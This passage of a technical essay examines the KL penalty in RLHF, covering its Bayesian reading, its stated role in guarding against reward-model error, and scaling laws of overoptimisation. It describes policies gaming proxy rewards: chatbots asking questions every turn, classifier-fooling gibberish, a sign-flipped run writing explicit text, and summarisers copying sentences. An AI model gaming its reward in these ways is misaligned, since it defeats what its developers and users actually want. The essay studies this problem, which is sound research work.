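The music rules left out most of what makes a melody good, and the pretrained network, as the reference policy, supplied some of the missing information. Unfamiliar melodies were not the problem, since checking whether a note is in key works equally well for a conventional tune and a bizarre one. In the usual safety reading, by contrast, the reward model may be accurate only on familiar responses, and the reference policy marks the region where the reward can be trusted.

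### Learning from recorded conversations

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) brought the two concerns closer together by applying the same objective to chatbots. The team put more than 40 dialogue models online, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, and trained new models on this data without letting them interact with people. They wanted to be able to test a chatbot before releasing it, in case it had learned something inappropriate.

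Learning offline makes the over-estimation problem that G-learning addressed much worse. An ordinary learner that overrates an action will try it, receive a low reward and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets that feedback, so training pushes it towards the responses least covered by its data, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows a great many of these. The KL penalty counters this by favouring replies that are realistic and likely to resemble the recordings.

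The penalty would serve that purpose even if every recorded reward were right, because the learner would still have to guess the long-run value of replies that nobody had tried. Fox and colleagues could reduce their penalty as more data came in, but here the data was fixed.

The rewards were also doubtful. Most were based on the users' side of the conversation: how positive their messages were, how long they kept chatting, how many words they typed and how often they typed "ha". The chatbot was also rewarded for asking questions, and the team knew it could easily exploit this reward.

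Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalised versions wrote more plausible sentences and became noticeably cheerful and polite. Ninety people rated the chatbots on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The unpenalised chatbot totalled 11.91 out of 35, and the three penalised ones scored between 13.98 and 14.67. Fluency rose from 2.36 without the penalty to between 3.24 and 3.73 with it. None of the chatbots was very good, and the best score for overall quality was 2.60 out of 7.

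According to a footnote, the penalised chatbots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model they had started from, but people did not rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues thought this was because the rewards failed to cover everything that makes a conversation good. Training had improved the proxy reward without improving the conversations. The penalty seems to have prevented most of the damage from optimising that reward, but the pretrained model was about as good without any reinforcement learning.

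When the team trained a chatbot with the KL penalty on the question reward alone, the chatbot got a total rating of 14.71, the second highest of eight chatbots trained on single rewards, and the highest fluency score of the eight. The question reward had encouraged nonsense, but it did no obvious harm once the chatbot had to stay near ordinary language.

The team wrote that in dialogue "the true reward function is unknown", so simply maximising the reward could make conversations worse. This is Goodhart's law, although they didn't name it, and they gave it as a reason why a pretrained prior may be especially important. Their experiment can't separate this effect from the problem of learning offline. The constant questions look like reward exploitation, because questions earned reward, but the garbled sentences could have come from either problem.

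### The Bayesian interpretation

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues interpreted the KL penalty as part of Bayesian inference rather than mainly as a restraint. They argued that penalised training updates a prior distribution in light of evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and the optimal policy is the updated distribution, or posterior.

To see why, first subtract a constant from all the rewards so that none is above zero. This doesn't change the optimal policy. Now imagine that each response y to a prompt passes a test with probability exp(r(y)/β), so the best possible response always passes and worse ones pass less often. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response, given that it passed, is

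ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the overall pass rate. This is the same formula as the optimum of the penalised reward.

In the rice example, the proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 5, which become −5, −4 and 0. At β = 1 the update looks like this:

| | Prior | Chance of passing | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.700 | 0.0067 | 0.0047 | 0.235 |
| Correct | 0.290 | 0.0183 | 0.0053 | 0.265 |
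| Confident and wrong | 0.010 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.499 |

The posterior is the β = 1 policy from before. Someone could produce it without training by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every response that failed the test, here 98 per cent of them. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as another way of doing the same inference. Training instead searches for the closest distribution the network can represent, an approach statisticians call variational inference.

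Removing the penalty removes the prior, and the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it differs from reward hacking and from failing to explore. Even a learner that sampled every possible sequence equally often would have the same collapsed optimum, because the objective does not reward keeping a distribution.

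On this view, the KL penalty is part of the goal. A developer who wants text like the original model's but with more of what people prefer has to include the original model in the objective. The tuned model's text should be fluent and varied because the prior's was.

They also make what they call a double dissociation argument. Reinforcement learning without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, while Generative Distributional Control (GDC), which trains a model to match a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

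The interpretation caught on to some extent. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes a different way to train on human preferences, uses it and warns that without the KL term, reinforcement learning discourages diversity. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), repeats the argument and its conclusion that reinforcement learning "is not an adequate formal framework" for fine-tuning language models. Lambert describes the retention motive more informally, saying that the starting model has a style worth staying close to.

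### Objections to the Bayesian interpretation

Korbak and colleagues cite studies in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and other tasks where maximising a reward made text less fluent and less diverse. If a reward were perfect, its highest-scoring response would be fluent, so collapse onto that response would reduce only diversity. The loss of fluency in those studies therefore suggests that their rewards left fluency out, which makes them poor evidence for what happens when the reward is right. The rewards for the 2019 chatbot, which is on their list, certainly had gaps.

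Variety may not always be worth having, either. Someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze has no use for slightly longer ones. When people do want variety, rewarding it is more direct than keeping the policy close to the reference policy. If a café owner wants ten possible names, a reward that scores each name separately is highest when the best name is repeated ten times, but a reward that scores the whole list can penalize repetition so that the best list is varied.

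Korbak and colleagues have a partial answer. A range of outputs can help even when only one answer is right, as when a model works through a problem several times and the most common result is taken as its answer. This is a good reason to preserve some variety in today's models, but only because they make mistakes. A model that always found the right answer would gain nothing from taking a vote.

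Another difficulty is that the developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the evidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, that strength is given as part of the problem. The confident wrong answer about rice is rare at β = 5 and the most likely answer at β = 1, and Bayes' rule does not favour either setting. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on such settings. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove the same equivalence in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, but complain more bluntly that β has no clear meaning and that the target distribution is only implicit.

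They prefer methods like GDC, in which the developer writes down the target first. Such methods can require, for instance, that half of all generated texts mention women. A reward that scores one text at a time can't express that. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because if the reference policy mentioned men nine times as often as women in equally rewarded texts, the optimum would too.

A Bayesian update on poor evidence can give wrong answers, as the rice table does half the time even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley recognise that reward models are proxies and that language models can exploit their errors, but they discuss this as a separate limitation of RLHF. They distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the target. A Goodhart effect like the one in the rice example is a case of choosing the wrong target. Since the KL penalty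 helps define the target, including the penalty does not guarantee that the target is good.

A Bayesian can still treat the prior as protection. If the reward model is unreliable, its scores are weak evidence and should move the prior less, which means using a larger β. And if the pretrained model already produces mostly sensible text, the reward model only has to be right about such text. This view is very close to the safety reading and uses the same formula. They differ on whether the prior deserves its weight because people want its distribution for its own sake or because they don't trust the reward enough to abandon it.

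### Fluency and diversity under an exact reward

The exact-reward test gives different results for the penalty's two intended purposes, fluency and retention. An exact reward would already cover fluency, because a perfect judge of melodies would mark down a random-sounding tune without help from a pretrained network. Developers who rely on the penalty for fluency are therefore using it to fill a gap in the reward. That puts this purpose on the safety side, even though Jaques and colleagues presented it mostly as a matter of retaining knowledge.

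Preserving diversity remains a reason for the penalty unless the reward scores whole sets of responses, as in the café example, rather than one response at a time.

If the KL penalty is needed to preserve fluency and variety, models trained on verifiable rewards should need it more than most, because a program that checks a final answer scores neither the fluency of the reasoning nor the variety of the solutions. Yet according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning, at least before the models began using tools on a large scale. Either the models kept enough fluency and variety without it, or the developers cared more about correct answers.

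## Staying where the reward model is valid: how the stated purpose changed from 2019 to 2024

A reward model learns from examples that people have judged, so it may be badly wrong about text unlike those examples. When Ziegler and colleagues brought the KL penalty to RLHF in 2019, they described it as a way to keep the language model's text within the range where the reward model is valid. They took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it mainly to preserve what a network had learned.

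### Three purposes in one sentence

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the KL penalty. It was meant to act as an entropy bonus, keep the policy near "the range where r is valid" (r is the reward model), and encourage "coherence and topicality" in the style tasks.

An entropy bonus rewards only variety, whereas the KL penalty also favours responses that are likely under the reference policy.

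The team trained a policy without the penalty to continue passages of fiction so that a sentiment classifier, built from Amazon reviews, would rate the result as positive. The policy gave every prompt nearly the same continuation, a string of words such as "These", "instantly" and "easily" with exclamation marks. Adding an entropy bonus made the strings more varied, but they were still gibberish. Both policies scored about +8.0 on average, which corresponds to a 99.97 per cent probability that the text was positive.

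The gibberish could illustrate either of the other two purposes. Few readers would call it cheerful, so the classifier stopped being a valid measure of sentiment once the text no longer resembled real reviews. But the classifier was also never meant to judge whether text made sense, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent. The paper's other remarks about the penalty mostly concern this second problem. For instance, the team describes less natural samples as the downside of a larger divergence, and the conclusion presents the penalty as a way to stay close to natural language.

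The paper also has a passage on AI safety, which discusses learning from people and does not mention the KL penalty. The paper argues that proposed methods for supervising AI, such as having models debate each other, require humans and models to communicate, and that training on human preferences is a step towards this.

But the team did worry about exploitation. They tried using one network as both policy and reward model, partly hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough that "the policy cannot exploit it". This failed because they had at most 60,000 labels to train the reward model but two million episodes for the policy.

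### Setting the divergence in advance

The team's reason for fixing the divergence in the style tasks, and letting β vary, was practical. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. They therefore kept adjusting β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

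With the target of 6 nats used for descriptiveness, a divergence of 6.3 gives e = 0.05 and raises β by 0.5 per cent. A divergence of 9 would give e = 0.5, but the cut-off limits it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 adjustments to double.

Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so the sentiment target of 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token. The tokens sampled from the trained policy were typically about 1.5 times as probable as under the reference policy. That seems mild, and so do the published samples, in which characters smile a great deal and say kind things about each other.

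But a divergence of 10 nats also allows much stranger behaviour. If a policy writes only one kind of text and keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities within that kind, its divergence is log(1/q), where q is the probability of that kind of text under the reference policy. At 10 nats, the policy could write only text that the reference policy produces about once in 22,000 samples. The team did not derive either target from a measurement of where the reward model was accurate.

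### Fluent text that was as bad as possible

During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty, since −(r + β · KL) equals −r − β · KL. Training therefore minimised the reward model's score while keeping the policy near natural language.

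The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The policy was now being trained to get low ratings, so it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller stop a training run that had gone wrong.

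The reward model had correctly learned that labellers disliked explicit text, so the policy was exploiting an accurate judgment rather than an error. The penalty also worked as intended, which made the result worse. Without it, the reversed reward would probably have produced gibberish; with it, the policy produced fluent text that the team called "maximally bad output". Keeping the new policy near the reference policy did not rule out explicit text, because the reference policy could already write it.

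### Summaries that copied

In the summarisation tasks, the signs were correct and the KL penalty was applied, but the models still learned to copy whole sentences from the source. They did so 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news.

Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. They preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences to the human summaries about as often, in 97 per cent of comparisons for Reddit and 89 per cent for news.

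The copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For the original model, the figure was 6 out of 30 on each dataset. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a sentence copied from an article is usually true to it.

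But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Checking for copying is quick, and the team suspected that some labellers used it as a shortcut. The team concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality it wanted the model to learn.

The penalty was poorly suited to preventing this because copied sentences are fluent and on topic, and the original model already copied some of the time. The original model began about 10 per cent of its news summaries with the article's first three words, compared with 78 per cent for the trained model.

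The penalty was also weak. The team scaled the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's responses. At β = 0.1, the value used for news, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for each standard deviation of extra reward. At 0.03, the value used for Reddit posts, the factor is about 300 trillion. Actual training probably stopped well short of that optimum. A much larger β might have reduced the copying, but it would also have reduced anything useful the policy learned from the labels.

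Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts and tried to improve the labels instead. They trained their labellers closely, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored the labellers' agreement with the researchers. Labellers choosing between two summaries agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

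### From a valid range to reward hacking

The stated purpose of the penalty became narrower in later papers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to general requests and produced InstructGPT. Its team and the 2020 team both shared members with the 2019 team at OpenAI. At Google, *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labels with a language model's judgments. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested a form of RLHF that reduces computing requirements by training only a small set of added weights.

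| | What the penalty does about the reward model | Other purposes stated alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | keeps the policy near "the range where r is valid" | entropy bonus; coherence and topicality in the style tasks |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | avoids outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training" | entropy bonus |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | serves "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model" | none |
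| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | "helps prevent" drift towards poor or unnatural text that scores highly, called "reward hacking" | none |
| Sidahmed and colleagues, 2024 | "ensures that the samples scored by the RM are in-distribution"; prevents reward hacking | none |

By 2020, coherence was no longer listed as a purpose of the KL penalty. Labellers now judged summaries as a whole, so the reward could cover coherence, and the reference policy had already been trained on human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also explained the entropy bonus more fully: it encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode.

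Their wording referred to the outputs the reward model was trained on, rather than the range where it is valid. The training range is easier to check, but the two can differ. A reward model may score unfamiliar text correctly, or it may have learned to score familiar text incorrectly, as the copying summarisers show.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues stated which harm the KL penalty was meant to reduce, but not how it would do so. They dropped the entropy bonus from the explanation, although the mathematics hadn't changed and the penalty still contained one. Their explanation is only part of a sentence, so they may have left these details out for brevity.

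RLHF had made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, even with the KL penalty, so they also added a separate term that raised the probability of text from the original training data. The KL penalty applies only to responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it does not directly control the model's abilities elsewhere. Because the second term was meant to preserve those abilities, it became easier to describe the KL penalty purely as a guard on the reward.

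When the 2023 paper uses the phrase "reward hacking", it cites two AI safety papers from 2016, one by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter and the other *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, were also on the 2019 team, which did not cite it.

Lee and colleagues also explained the penalty's effect on coherence differently. In 2019, incoherent text showed that the style reward didn't account for coherence, so the penalty had to. By 2023, the same kind of text, when it scored highly, was considered reward hacking, and the penalty was meant to prevent it.

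Citations still reflected older ideas. Lee and colleagues called the penalty optional and compared it to natural policy gradients, which limit each update rather than the total distance from a frozen model. A later version of their paper replaced the comparison with a citation of Fox and colleagues' work on G-learning. Neither source had proposed the KL term as a defence against a flawed reward model.

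Sidahmed and colleagues combined the 2020 mechanism with the 2023 warning. They say that staying near the reference policy keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, which prevents reward hacking. Three of them had also worked on the 2023 paper, and much of the wording is the same, so the two papers are not independent evidence of a change across the field. Both make the claim while summarising standard RLHF, rather than as a finding from their own experiments.

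### The argument from distribution shift

The safety purpose in these papers is based on an argument about distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The argument assumes that a reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data, and that a policy with a low KL divergence from the reference policy produces such responses. If both assumptions are true, the reward model's errors should stay small, and raising the score it gives should usually improve the responses.

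The first premise is partly true. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied the training data 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

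But average accuracy can hide consistent errors. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When an improvement made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the better version only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people. This bias towards length appeared in ordinary, readable summaries, so a policy could exploit it without moving far from the training data. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over supervised training.

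The copying summarisers show a more basic problem. If labellers reward the wrong thing, a reward model can match their judgements very well and still be wrong about quality, and limiting distribution shift does not help with that.

The second premise depends on whether the reference policy's outputs resemble the reward model's training data. In the style tasks from 2019 that added no new labels during training, the match was exact because the reference policy generated all the examples. In 2020, the examples came from several policies and from people. The Google teams trained reward models for Reddit summaries on OpenAI's comparisons, but their reference policies were versions of Google's PaLM 2.

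In one experiment, Sidahmed and colleagues trained a policy to summarise text messages using a reward model trained on Reddit summaries. The text conversations differed from the reward model's training data, and staying near the reference policy could not change that. Even so, with all weights trained, the larger model's summaries beat the baseline's 73.2 per cent of the time, according to another language model, compared with 50 per cent before reinforcement learning. The reward model seems to have been useful outside its training distribution, so the result does not support the claim that the penalty "ensures" that samples resemble the reward model's training data.

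A limit on KL divergence limits an average, even when the distributions match at the start. In the rice example, 1.67 nats was enough to raise a wrong answer from 1 per cent of responses to about half. At 10 nats, half of a policy's responses could be of a kind that the reference policy produces once in two billion responses. The style reward models learned from 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, so their training data would almost certainly have included no such response. A policy that just used slightly more cheerful words throughout could have the same divergence.

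Distance is also not a reliable guide to the reward model's accuracy. In the style tasks, 5,000 labels on the original model's text worked about as well as 5,000 collected while the policy was changing. The reward model could evidently still judge happy writing after the policy had moved 10 nats, and descriptive writing after it had moved 6. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model, trained only on Reddit summaries, agreed with labellers about news summaries 66.5 per cent of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9 per cent of the time.

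For summarisation in 2019, however, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting judgments during training because they expected a policy far from the original to cause a large distribution shift for the reward model. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries about 65 per cent of the time over those from a model trained with the same number of labels, all collected at the start.

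Both versions had the KL penalty. If the penalty alone had kept the reward model accurate, new labels should have made little difference. The team warned that training runs varied considerably, so the comparison is noisy, but it suggests the penalty was not enough.

But new labels could not correct a shared mistake about what made a good summary. The model trained with continuing feedback copied 98 per cent of the time when summarising news, and the team thought collecting labels during training had made the labellers' shortcuts harder to detect.

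The distribution-shift argument is most convincing for text as strange as the gibberish, which the classifier plainly misjudged and a penalty based on natural language made much less likely. "Mitigate" is therefore more accurate than "ensures". The argument also does not establish how many nats of KL divergence are too many, although Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a reward model before its scores became misleading.

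## KL distance as a measure of how hard a proxy has been optimised

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model to find out how far they could optimise against it before its scores became useless. Each policy had a different penalty coefficient β and so ended at a different distance from the reference policy. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries that people had written.

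The summaries improved over short KL distances. At larger distances, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. The team published samples from one policy that had reached 250 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had chosen 6 and 10 nats for their style tasks.

KL distance suits this kind of chart better than β because it measures how far a policy moved from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues had found that runs with the same β can end at very different KL distances. KL distance can be calculated from the probabilities that two models give to the same text, without human judgments, and it also works for methods that have no penalty.

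### The KL distance of best-of-n

One such method, best-of-n, draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so it optimises the proxy without training anything. Stiennon and colleagues used it with n up to 2,048 to compare their reward models with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they optimised for ROUGE.

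They also gave a formula for the KL distance of best-of-n, which is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive it, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The density for a single draw is 1, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio. Averaging its logarithm over the best-of-n distribution gives

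log n + (n−1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n−1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n under that distribution.

| n | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Each tenfold increase in n eventually adds about 2.3 nats. Going from 6 nats to 10 therefore takes 60 times as many samples.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. This is nearly true for long responses, which rarely repeat, but not for the rice example, which has only three possible responses. In that example, even a policy that always gives the confident wrong answer has a KL distance of only 4.61 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 for best-of-1,000.

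### Why reward rises with the square root

Charts of overoptimisation often use the square root of KL distance rather than the distance itself. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic noticed that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL during training.

Their explanation concerns small changes to a policy. Suppose a policy gives each of two responses with probability 0.5, and training raises the probability of the better one to 0.6. The KL divergence is then 0.020 nats. Raising the probability to 0.7 instead doubles the gain in reward, but raises the divergence to 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The reward changes in proportion to the shift in probability, while KL divergence changes with the square of that shift, because the divergence is at its minimum at the reference policy and is therefore flat there. The reward is not flat there, because nobody has yet optimised the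 policy for it.

The Anthropic researchers took the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed within the region where this approximation holds. But the line is weak evidence that a policy has changed only a little, because it can continue far beyond that region. If the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy under the KL penalty shifts the whole curve upwards without changing its width. A shift of s has a KL divergence of s²/(2σ²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2·KL), which is linear in √KL at any distance.

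### A reward model in place of people

Tracing the decline accurately with human judgments would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It judged 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these judgments and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

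The gold score rose and then fell. With d for √KL, two curves described the pattern well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b have different values for the two methods and for different reward models. (The paper uses α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient.)

For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b. The gain has disappeared by d = a/b, which is twice the distance in d and four times the KL distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 4 nats, or about the best of 150 responses, and return to its starting level at 16 nats. (The paper labels its chart of maximum gold scores with α/2β, but that expression gives the location of the peak and not its height.)

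For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d. The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL distance is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Because a/b is in an exponent, small changes in b move the peak considerably. With a at 1, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41.

The curves were useful for prediction. The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it fitted the new results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve had an easier test, since the team chose its form after seeing all the data and then checked whether a fit to the shorter distances extended to the longer ones. They warn that this curve probably fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite. They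 never found a satisfactory curve for the proxy score, which is the score developers can see.

Larger proxy reward models gave a smaller b, so the peak came later and the decline was gentler. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

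Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

These results depend on treating the gold model as correct by definition. One published example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was a sponge, which is the usual answer. The best of 100 was a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. An experiment with a synthetic judge can show how a proxy departs from its labels, but not how the labels depart from what people want. The copied summaries of 2019 would have looked like a success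 in this experiment, because the labellers preferred them.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart effects into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues later used these categories to interpret their curves.

A regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among responses with a proxy score of c, the average true reward is

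c · (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

If the true reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, a response with a proxy score of 5 has an expected true reward of 4. The proxy score overstates the true reward, but choosing a response with a higher proxy score still gives a higher true reward on average. Noise of this kind can therefore slow improvement but can't reverse it. Since the gold score did fall, there must have been another kind of Goodhart effect or noise of a different shape, such as the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

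An extremal effect occurs when optimisation takes a policy outside the conditions in which the proxy was a good guide. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping. The team had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They expected extremal effects to explain most of the decline, and so most of *b*. They linked regressional effects to *a*, because noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy from the start.

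Causal Goodhart effects arise when a proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. The team thought such effects would look much like regressional ones in their data. Adversarial effects require a policy that deliberately manipulates the proxy, which the team didn't think their models could do. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

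This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The team fitted a and b to the overall scores and never varied noise, distribution shift or misleading correlations separately. A fall in b as reward models get larger fits their account, but also any other account in which larger models make fewer exploitable errors.

### The penalty as early stopping

All of these reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty of zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues repeated the training with different penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each.

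At a given KL distance, a policy had about the same gold score whether or not it was trained with a penalty. With a larger penalty, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner. The team compared this to early stopping, in which a developer ends training before the policy gets worse.

The penalty improved the proxy score at each KL distance. This is expected in theory, since the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward possible for its KL divergence. But the gold score, which represents the true reward, did not improve measurably, so the gap between the two scores was always larger with the penalty.

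The team cautioned in both the introduction and the results that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy, which slows the growth of KL distance from the initial policy. They noted that this indirect limit seemed to produce less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

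The penalty can still be a safeguard if it acts like early stopping, because stopping early is itself protective. In the Stiennon experiment, a policy optimised to a moderate distance wrote better summaries than one optimised until the reward model was anti-correlated with people's preferences. A penalty may also be more convenient than a fixed number of training steps, because a sufficiently large one makes the distance level off, so exactly when training ends matters less.

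The KL penalty's protection depends on knowing where to stop. In the synthetic experiment, the gold score shows where the peak is. A developer with only a proxy sees a score that keeps rising, as in the rice table, and has to pay people to judge samples from policies at several KL distances. With those judgments, the developer could also train without a penalty and keep the best checkpoint. If Gao and colleagues are right, that policy would be about as good as one trained with the penalty.

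### Why equal distances can mean different damage

KL distance doesn't mean the same thing for every method, which makes a fixed limit in nats less useful as a safety rule. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed this. When best-of-n and PPO policies had the same average proxy reward, labellers found their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policies were further from the reference policy.

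Gao and colleagues confirmed that reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to make it decline. Without a penalty, the KL distance in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. The methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and then reached a higher peak gold score.

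The rice example shows how large the difference can be. Under best-of-7, the chance of getting the confident wrong answer is 1 − 0.99⁷, about 7 per cent, and the chance that all seven draws are vague is 0.7⁷, about 8 per cent. The rest of the time, the result is the correct answer. A penalised optimum with β = 1.22 is almost exactly as far from the reference policy:

| | KL distance (nats) | Confident and wrong | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
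|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-7 | 0.87 | 7% | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Penalised optimum, β = 1.22 | 0.86 | 31% | 1.87 | −0.28 |

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so if the wrong answer ranks first, it doesn't matter whether it scores 5 or 500. The penalised optimum also depends on the size of the score, so one badly inflated score attracts much more probability. Best-of-n isn't safe either, since its expected true reward at n = 100 is −0.90, and other errors in the proxy could favour the penalised optimum instead. Still, a KL distance of 0.87 nats doesn't show whether the policy is much better or much worse than the reference policy.

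A policy can also move far from the reference policy in KL distance without affecting either reward. For example, opening every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference policy uses once in a thousand answers adds 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and add that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance. They conclude that KL distance is a good measure of optimisation for one fixed method, but not for comparing methods.

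### Does distance predict the decline?

The claim that KL distance predicts overoptimisation is easily confused with the claims that KL distance causes it and that penalising KL distance prevents it. The 2022 experiment supports the first claim well, but only for one method in one setting. Later work extended that claim to methods that don't use a separate reward model.

Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), rearrange the formula for the penalised optimum to replace the reward with the policy's density ratios. Training then needs only pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4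 judged the results against human-written summaries.

Quality again rose and then fell with KL distance. In runs with a weak constraint, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well and had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the same kind of curve as for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the logarithm in the 2022 formula.

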